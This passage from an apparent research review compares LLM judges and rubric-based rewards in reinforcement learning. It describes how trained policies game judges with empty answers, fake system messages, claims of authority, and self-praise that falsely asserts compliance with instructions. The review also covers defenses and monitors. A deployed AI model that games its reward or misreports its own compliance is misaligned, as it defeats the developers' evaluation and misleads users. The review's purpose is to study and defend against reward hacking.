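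*QUBRIC* is a method for rewriting vague questions into specific ones and then writing criteria that contain the facts the judge needs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used it to train a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, and repeated the training with two other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the final grading on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal work:

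| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the smallest judge scored highest on two of the three tests. The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no advantage when Sonnet also graded the test. According to the paper, Sonnet rewarded longer answers in training, so more of that policy's test answers ran into the length limit.

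Results elsewhere are mixed. *RISED* (2026), which trains AI agents with rubrics, compared judges of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 32B judge produced the best policy, the 14B judge kept most of the gain, and the 8B judge was consistently worse. In *EvoLM* (2026), a 1.7B judge produced the best policy, although larger judges were far more accurate on standard tests of judging. But the model being trained in *EvoLM* also writes the rubrics, so the judges were not compared on the same rubric, and a weak judge may force the model to write clearer criteria. Xie and colleagues also got a better policy from a specially trained 1.7B judge than from an ordinary 8B one.

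### Why the results differ

In absolute terms, the judges in *QUBRIC* differed by less than two points and those of Liu and colleagues by more than four. But the *QUBRIC* policies also gained less from training:

| Experiment | Average gain over untrained model | Best judge minus worst | Difference as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench, last step | 8.2 points | 3.9 points | 47% |
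| Liu and colleagues, HealthBench | 6.4 points | 4.3 points | 67% |
| *QUBRIC*, Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 2.6 points | 1.5 points | 58% |
| *QUBRIC*, Arena-Hard, creative writing | 4.1 points | 1.9 points | 46% |
| *QUBRIC*, PLawBench | 4.7 points | 1.5 points | 32% |

By this measure the studies are much closer, so *QUBRIC* can't show that the judge is unimportant. It also doesn't prove that the judge matters, because differences this small could easily be chance.

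Zhang, Feng and colleagues attribute their result to their criteria being self-contained, so that a judge can apply them without outside knowledge. All but 59 of the 5,386 criteria they examined were of this kind. Other judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more on the self-contained criteria (average kappa 0.72) than on the other 59 (0.61). Self-contained criteria may help, but they can't be the whole explanation. The rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues were also mostly self-contained, with almost half of their weight on criteria that spell out a specific claim and only 3.6% on criteria that required the judge to check whether something was true. GPT-4o-mini still gave a great deal of undeserved credit.

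The range of judges probably matters more, because *QUBRIC* didn't include one known to be poor. People checked 100 verdicts and agreed with Qwen3-235B on 83 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 81. Qwen3-235B's errors were mostly false positives (16 of 17), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were mostly false negatives (18 of 19). The policies trained with the two judges still ended up within two points of each other on every test. This is encouraging for someone who has to replace one good judge with another, even a noticeably stricter one, but it doesn't show whether a poor judge would be good enough.

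Aggregation and the judge's instructions differ too. *QUBRIC* asks for one yes-or-no verdict per call, Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole list into a single call, and the other two studies ask for a single overall rating. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the effect of such choices with repeated runs on the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They trained two small policies with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and with GPT-OSS-20B, and varied whether the judge wrote its explanation before or after its verdict. GPT-OSS-120B did the final grading. The scores below are averages over four test sets:

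| Judge and order of output | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy | Qwen3-1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, explanation first | 27.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen 3B, verdict first | 29.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, explanation first | 28.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, verdict first | 28.6 | 42.0 |

With both policies, having the small judge give its verdict before its explanation helped more than replacing it with a model almost seven times the size. The authors suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken explanation and then follows it. Reasoning first had helped in Pan and colleagues' tests on fixed answers, but those judges were much more capable. So the best instructions depend on the judge, and a comparison that gives every judge the same prompt may partly measure how well the prompt suits each one.

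The same experiments compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. For the Qwen3-1.7B policy, the average gap between the two judges was 0.4 points with yes-or-no verdicts and 1.9 points with ratings. For the other policy, the gap was just under two points with either format. This modestly supports the idea that yes-or-no verdicts make the choice of judge less important.

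Training length explains some of the conflict. Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical runs had the same HealthBench score after 50 steps, and the run with the weak judge only started to decline after step 200. *QUBRIC* trained for 60 steps of about the same size, at roughly a quarter of the learning rate, so any harm from a poor judge might not have had time to appear. But Liu and colleagues found their large differences after only 800 prompts, so a short run doesn't guarantee similar policies.

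The size of the policy seems less important, so *QUBRIC*'s 32B model may be no harder to mislead than a smaller one. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14B and 32B policies with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though the panel scored the larger policies higher overall. They never trained these sizes with the strong judge, so no one knows whether the gap between judges would shrink as policies grow.

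Chance could account for much of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and neither *QUBRIC* nor *Rubrics as Rewards* reports repeated runs for its judge comparisons. Liu and colleagues repeated only the science runs. If single runs vary by several points, the differences in *QUBRIC* and *Rubrics as Rewards* mean little, and the exact ranking in *Judging the Judges* isn't reliable either. The contrast Mahmoud and colleagues found between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B is less likely to be chance, because it appears in both domains and grows steadily over many checkpoints.

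The choice of final grader can change how the training judges rank, as when GPT-4o-mini fell behind DeepSeek. It can also reverse the conclusion, as in the science comparison, where one grader preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%. The safest comparisons use at least one grader, and preferably more, from a model family that supplied none of the training judges.

### The same judge in two set-ups

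GPT-OSS-120B shows why it's risky to call a model a good or bad judge without saying how the developer used it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, it agreed with the frontier panel on 92% of verdicts and trained the better policy. In Liu and colleagues' work, it came third of five, and the policy it trained wrote extremely long answers.

The damage from those long answers depends on the test. The main results of Liu and colleagues allow answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Their table of answer lengths comes from a smaller test of 1,000 conversations with a cap of 1,024 tokens, or about 4,000 characters:

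| Training judge | Score, long cap | Score, short cap | Answers reaching about 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.257 | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.296 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.208 | 97.0% |

Under the short cap, the policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B scored below the untrained model because nearly all of its answers were cut off. Under the long cap, it scored considerably above the untrained model. The policy trained by Gemini, the worst of the five in the main results, ranked second of the four here. The 0.208 is not the judge's result in the main comparison.

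The two studies also differ on which judge led to longer answers. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B. In those of Liu and colleagues, they grew to 2.4 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and at least 2.9 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

The instructions are a plausible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues required the judge to explain each verdict and refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing. A careful judge following those instructions is unlikely to reward extra text. Liu and colleagues asked for one overall rating with no explanation and little or no reasoning beforehand, so the judge could reward an answer for looking thorough. The policies, rubrics and length limits also differed, so the instructions may not be the only cause. Testing both prompts with both judges on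 one policy would settle the question.

Someone copying a rubric is better off testing candidate judges with the prompt and task they will be used for. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) did this before training on medical rubrics. It compared five candidates with reference judgments on only 40 answers from its policy, covering every kind of decision the training would need, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat GPT-OSS-120B. Such a check can't reveal what the policy will later learn to exploit, but it costs almost nothing.

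A length penalty can also easily remove some of the difference between judges without changing the judge. When Liu and colleagues added one to the reward from GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score under the short cap rose from 0.296 to 0.314, close to DeepSeek's.

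## How trained models come to exploit a judge's errors

Testing a judge on a policy's early answers can't reveal errors the judge makes only on answers the policy hasn't yet learned to write. Some researchers look for these errors by giving judges worthless answers to score. Others plant a known bias in a judge and train a policy against that judge. Both approaches help explain why a policy exploits some errors and never finds others.

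### Worthless answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer to each problem and only had to decide whether the answer from the model being trained matched it. That model stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase introducing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

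The team then gave several judges ten worthless answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases that introduce a solution, written in four languages. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, Qwen2.5-7B 9.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. Larger judges were often worse than smaller ones. Leaving the question out of the judge prompt reliably helped, but asking for reasoning first or taking a majority vote didn't.

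Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten test answers, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). This protection is in the judge's weights, so someone who copies only the rubric doesn't get it.

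### Exposure

Knowing what a judge accepts isn't enough to predict what a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce a worthless pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewarded answers per training step the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

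Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer. They measured how often each judge accepted 14 types of worthless answer. The untrained policy wrote these only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This varied how often the policy wrote each type without changing how often a judge accepted it.

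The policy exploited its judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 runs, and ranking them by the policy's habits alone would have done so in 2. In 5 runs, the pattern ranked highest on neither measure.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation set in. This happened after a pattern had been rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the delay. Exploitation did not set in within the 300 steps of a main run for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

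Six further runs used starting policies with only two planted patterns each. The table shows one run from each of two such pairings, both with the same judge and 256 answers per step:

| Starting policy | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| First | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
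| Second | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Second | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

For the claim of authority, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 gives about 3.33 rewarded answers per step. The judge accepts the empty explanation more often, but the first policy writes it too rarely for the higher acceptance rate to matter. The second policy writes the empty explanation more than twice as often as the first and exploits it first. So two developers with the same rubric and judge can run into different exploits if their policies write these kinds of answers at different rates.

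Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In a repeat of the first pairing, the empty explanation began to spread quickly 20 steps after the claim of authority did, and eventually replaced it. Once most answers in a group make a claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the group's average reward is close to 0.61. An answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time then has a positive advantage on average.

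### Accurate judges and hard prompts

Two of the judges were a small DeepSeek model and a version of it fine-tuned for judging. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a solution opener on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness because ordinary answers almost never take either form.

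Fine-tuning may be only part of the cause. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out made judges harder to fool.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

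$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. These rates give a successful trick an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, or about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. A trick that works 61% of the time is accepted more often than the average answer to a hard problem but slightly less often than the average answer to an easy one, so training on easy problems discourages it.

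The equivalent risk with rubrics would be highest on prompts where the policy rarely meets the criteria. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, because their judges only compared answers with a reference. They also used only one small policy, with planted habits, and their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources.

### Biases planted in rubric judges

Wang and colleagues did use rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the rubric. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

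| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Kind closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers. In both datasets, hacking began later for features with lower ratios. This fits the exposure account, because rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that often appear in them.

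Self-praise appeared last and did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The damage might not show on a general test such as Arena-Hard, where the instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. If the runs had ended at step 100, four of the six would have shown no sign of exploitation, which is a reason to be cautious about short comparisons of judges.

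The team also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which read samples of the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Someone with a copied rubric could use such an agent without having the original judge.

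Biases that no one planted also cause trouble. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score from a judge. The program ended up making the agent start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored. Calibrating a judge in this system on a small sample had also been misleading. The judge's exact agreement with human labels was 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

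### Faults in the rubric itself

A rubric can also reward a bad answer even when the judge applies it correctly, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in rubrics that language models wrote for questions the supplied evidence can't answer. One question requires a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

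For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest one. Opus 5 then checked the designed answer against a list of claims the evidence did and did not support. A rubric counted as exploited if the designed answer failed this check but scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the share ranged from 36% to 98%, except for rubrics based on the list of supported claims, none of which were exploited.

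Specific criteria sometimes made a rubric easier to exploit. A generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers was exploited on 64% of the difficult tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were exploited at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker can learn from a specific criterion exactly which false claim to make.

These faults probably persist with a different judge. When the team regraded 60 cases with Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, no case switched between "exploited" and "not exploited". But only 10 of the 60 answers had failed the evidence check, so there was little room for change.

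The exact rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. For the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol.

The results were also much better without an attacker. A model without access to the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 questions. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the generated rubric never gave the highest score to a dishonest one. Training probably falls between these two tests. The policy has no access to the rubric, but thousands of updates push it toward whatever the rubric rewards.

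### Blocking tricks and changing the reward

Blocking a known trick did not stop the policy from exploiting the judge when Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had originally. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

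A rubric can include similar protection. RIFL, a method that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention in *Rubric Dropout*, adds a fixed set of criteria that penalize known failures. This is probably weaker than a rule in code, because the judge can misapply these criteria too.

Changing how the reward is calculated can reduce exploitation without a list of known tricks. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, pays the rubric reward only when the final answer is correct. Removing this condition lowered the average test score from 59.0 to 57.1 but raised the total training reward. This condition works only for tasks with a known answer. For open-ended tasks, one option is to require related criteria to be met together, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

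Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. Answer A leads its group by five points on one criterion, and answer B leads by one point on each of five criteria. With dropout, both leads average 2.5 points, but A's is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while B's has a standard deviation of 1.1. The reward for being better in several ways is therefore steadier than the reward for exploiting one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

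They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on other benchmarks. The table shows average scores from steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
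| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the policy trained without dropout reached 67.5 before declining. But finding that peak requires a better judge or another reliable signal.

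Dropping similar criteria together worked better still. If two criteria cover the same thing, independent 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, worse than no intervention.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a rubric's weaknesses before the policy does. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs up to seven times. Rubrics hardly grew on average, so the gains came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

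Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In an ablation where the attacking model only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%, which suggests that the flawed answers are essential.

GPT-4.1-mini was the judge during the repairs. The team also tested the same rubrics with five other judges, which shows how much of the improvement carries over:

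| Gain in accuracy from repair | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of five other judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
| RM-Bench | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |
| RewardBench, difficult chats | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |

The repairs helped under every judge, though usually less than under the original one. But these tests used fixed pairs of answers, and no policy had been trained to exploit the rubrics or the judges.

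### Defenses written for another judge

Rubric Dropout works without any knowledge of the judge's faults, so someone with a copied rubric can simply turn it on. Criteria that target a particular judge's faults may be less portable, because those faults vary so much. Lyu and colleagues measured how often different judges accepted two of the worthless patterns:

| Judge | Lone symbol | Solution opener |
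|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

A developer using Qwen2.5-7B would have good reason to add a criterion against solution openers. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that criterion would do almost nothing, and the lone symbol would be an even bigger problem than with Qwen2.5-7B. All three models come from the same company and used the same judge prompt. The prompt probably matters too. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt and different questions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a solution opener only 12% of the time on one dataset.

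This suggests that criteria added to block one judge's faults may not block another's, and that a new judge has faults the rubric's writers never encountered. That is an inference, since none of these studies hardened a rubric against one judge and then trained a policy on it with another. The results from *Rubric Armor* are partial evidence against it, because they suggest that repairs to the rubric's own gaps carry over fairly well. The inference therefore applies mainly to criteria that compensate for a judge's mistakes.

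A direct test would start by training the same policy with two judges and recording what it learned to exploit under each. The experimenters would then write one set of defensive criteria for each judge and train new policies with every combination of judge and criteria, plus a run without defenses for each judge. Each combination would need several runs, and a separate panel of strong judges would measure exploitation. If the inference is right, each set of criteria should reduce exploitation much more under the judge it was written for than under the other.

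A first step that takes less compute would be to calculate each known pattern's exposure under both judges, with and without the defensive criteria. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers from each starting policy, about 5% of the answers in one training run, to estimate how often it wrote each pattern. But this covers only the listed patterns, and a new judge's worst fault may not be among them.

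## Generative reward models: judges trained for the task

When a developer trains the judge, as Zhao and colleagues did to make it reject worthless answers, part of the grading standard is in the judge's weights, and copying the rubric leaves that part out. Many trained judges are public, though, so a copier can often get the weights too.

### Three kinds of judge

| Kind of judge | What it produces | Where the grading standard is |
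|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number | In the weights |
| Prompted judge | Written verdicts from a general-purpose model | In the rubric, the judge prompt and the model's general training |
| Generative reward model | Written reasoning and a verdict from a model trained to grade | Partly in text, partly in weights trained for grading |

A generative reward model reads and writes text just as a prompted judge does, but it has been trained to grade. Its criteria can come from people, another model or the reward model itself, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains. A scalar reward model usually has no rubric to copy, and it gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model can reason differently on each run, so a developer can sample several verdicts and combine them.

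The early systems of 2025 mostly wrote their own grading criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes grading principles for each question and then critiques the answers. It first learned to imitate gradings that matched known preferences. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of +1 when it scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. The model receives the answers before it writes the principles, and it writes a new set on every attempt, so a saved set would contain criteria suited to those particular answers.

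Two similar systems appeared a month later. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges that learned to outline criteria and compare answers with a reference answer they had generated themselves. *RM-R1* (2025) trained judges to write "chains of rubrics", and in its ablations both imitation of good reasoning and reinforcement learning proved indispensable. Newer systems of similar size have since outperformed RM-R1. Some also write out less of their reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), for example, compresses the judge's reasoning into internal steps that never appear as ordinary text, which leaves even less for someone copying the rubric to read.

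### Rubric-ARM, step by step

Later systems often split the work between a model that writes the rubric and a model that applies it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained both in a system called Rubric-ARM. Each is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The writer sees only the prompt $x$ and produces a rubric $r$. The judge sees the prompt, the rubric and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and makes a choice $o$. The reinforcement learning data say which answer is better, $o^*$, but contain no correct rubrics. The two models share one objective:

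$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(o = o^*)\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x;\theta_r), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r;\theta_j)$$

In words, the writer's parameters $\theta_r$ and the judge's parameters $\theta_j$ should make the judge choose the better answer as often as possible. Training goes as follows:

1. Both models first imitate synthetic rubrics and gradings made from public datasets.
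2. The team freezes the writer and stores one rubric per prompt. GRPO then rewards the judge for choosing the better answer and for addressing every criterion before it decides.
3. The team freezes the judge and trains the writer. Each sampled rubric earns 1 if the judge chooses correctly with it and 0 if not.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on a new part of the data.

Suppose the writer samples eight rubrics for a prompt and the judge chooses correctly with six of them. Those six each get an advantage of 0.58, and the other two get −1.73. This reward doesn't measure whether the criteria are sound. An odd criterion is fully rewarded if it tips this particular judge toward the right answer, so the writer and judge can come to depend on each other's specific behavior.

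Training the writer before the judge, rather than after it, lowered average accuracy over ten sets of comparisons from 74.8% to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the updates. With stored rubrics, the only randomness is whether the judge chooses correctly, but when the writer trains, the rubrics vary too. Their proof that this makes the writer's updates noisier assumes that the writer's gradients aren't too small relative to the judge's.

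Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, slightly above the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 (74.0%). An earlier system trained only by imitation reached 70.1%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B acting as both rubric writer and judge averaged 58.9%. The ablations in the main text change only the training order and the format reward. None of them gives Rubric-ARM's rubrics to another judge, so they don't show how much of the 16-point gain over the untrained model someone could get by copying the rubrics alone.

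The rubric text also doesn't specify how Rubric-ARM rewards a policy. The training code has the policy write one answer without randomness, then compares each sampled answer with it twice, once in each order. The sampled answer's reward is 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many comparisons it wins. An ordinary judge that scores one answer at a time would give a different reward using the same rubric.

### When the copier's judge is better

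Losing the original judge's weights does not always make the results worse. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), written by two of the researchers behind Rubric-ARM, gives an example in which the user wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM's rubric states this requirement correctly. One answer has 16 p's and the other has 13, yet Rubric-ARM's judge chose the one with 13 in all six trials, three in each answer order. The researchers' newer system, ReVeR, wrote almost the same criterion, but its judge can run a short program to count letters, and it chose correctly all six times. The example is hand-picked, but in this case anyone with the rubric's text and a judge that can run code would have done better than someone with the original weights.

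Having the weights doesn't guarantee the original training results either. Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The model's score under the strictest measure of IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. When Liu and Wang trained the same model with the same kind of reward, that score fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, or by 2.5 after correcting for style.

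The policy had learned to praise its own compliance. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment and 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. For the untrained policy, the counts were 10 and 1. Such a claim can mislead a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't change a program's word count. Liu and Wang trained each policy once, and their training prompts may have differed from the original ones, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

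Between these two systems came RUBRIC-ARROW, which also trains a writer and a judge in turn but scores each answer separately. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict on criterion $k$ with

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities the judge assigns to the words "true" and "false" when it gives its verdict. Suppose two answers both meet two equally weighted criteria. For one answer the judge is 95% sure of both verdicts, which gives a score of 0.9. For the other it is 95% sure of the first and 55% sure of the second, which gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Yes-or-no verdicts would have tied them.

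This produces fewer ties, but it makes the reward depend on one model's confidence. A substitute judge could agree on every verdict and still rank the answers differently.

### What C2 gains from each part

Even a capable judge can be misled by a bad rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this with 300 difficult comparisons for which a model had written some rubrics that GPT-5 labeled good and some that it labeled bad. A judge trained from Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one.

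C2 therefore trains the judge to decide whether a rubric deserves trust. For each comparison, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 measures how each one changes that model's choice. Suppose the model gives the better answer a 40% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 70% counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 20% counts as misleading. One that raises it to only 45% counts as neither, because the model still favors the worse answer.

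Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the writer on pairs of the most helpful and most misleading rubrics, making the helpful rubric in each pair more likely relative to the misleading one. GRPO trains the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to choose the better answer. In use, the judge ignores any rubric it labels misleading and starts again without one.

With Qwen3-8B as the base model, C2 averaged 78.5% over four tests. An ordinary trained judge using rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, averaged 78.4%. With Tulu3-8B as the base model, C2 reached only 58.3%, compared with 70.4% for the judge using the larger model's rubrics. The weaker base model apparently couldn't make up for worse rubrics by checking them.

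C2's experiments come closest to separating the value of the text from that of the weights, because they replace the writer and the judge independently. These are averages over three of the tests:

| Rubric writer | Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trained without rubrics | 61.4% | 79.6% |
| Not trained to write them | Trained without rubrics | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained | Trained without rubrics | 62.7% | 81.2% |
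| Not trained to write them | Trained to check them | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Trained | Trained to check them | 64.5% | 83.5% |

With both base models, giving the trained writer's rubrics to the ordinary judge captured about 40% of C2's advantage over having no rubric. Someone who copied the rubrics without the judge would therefore lose about 60% of that advantage. The split is rough because the differences are only a few points. The ordinary judge had also been trained on 5,000 human-style preferences, so the loss might be larger with an untrained judge.

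C2's rubrics are also hard to reuse, because the rubric writer sees both answers and writes each rubric for that pair. "Helpful" here means helpful to the base model that C2 started from, so another judge might respond differently to the same text.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

Rubric-ARM and C2 train their judges on preferences between whole answers, which don't show whether an answer met each individual criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more direct and more expensive data from hired annotators, who decided whether an answer met each criterion in its rubric and explained why. For example, one criterion required every trail name in a hiking guide to be bold, italic and underlined, and the annotator marked it unmet because the names were only bold.

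Llama 4 Maverick first learned to imitate these gradings on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more then rewarded it for the share of criteria on which it matched the human verdict. The team measured agreement on separate human labels:

| Judge | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
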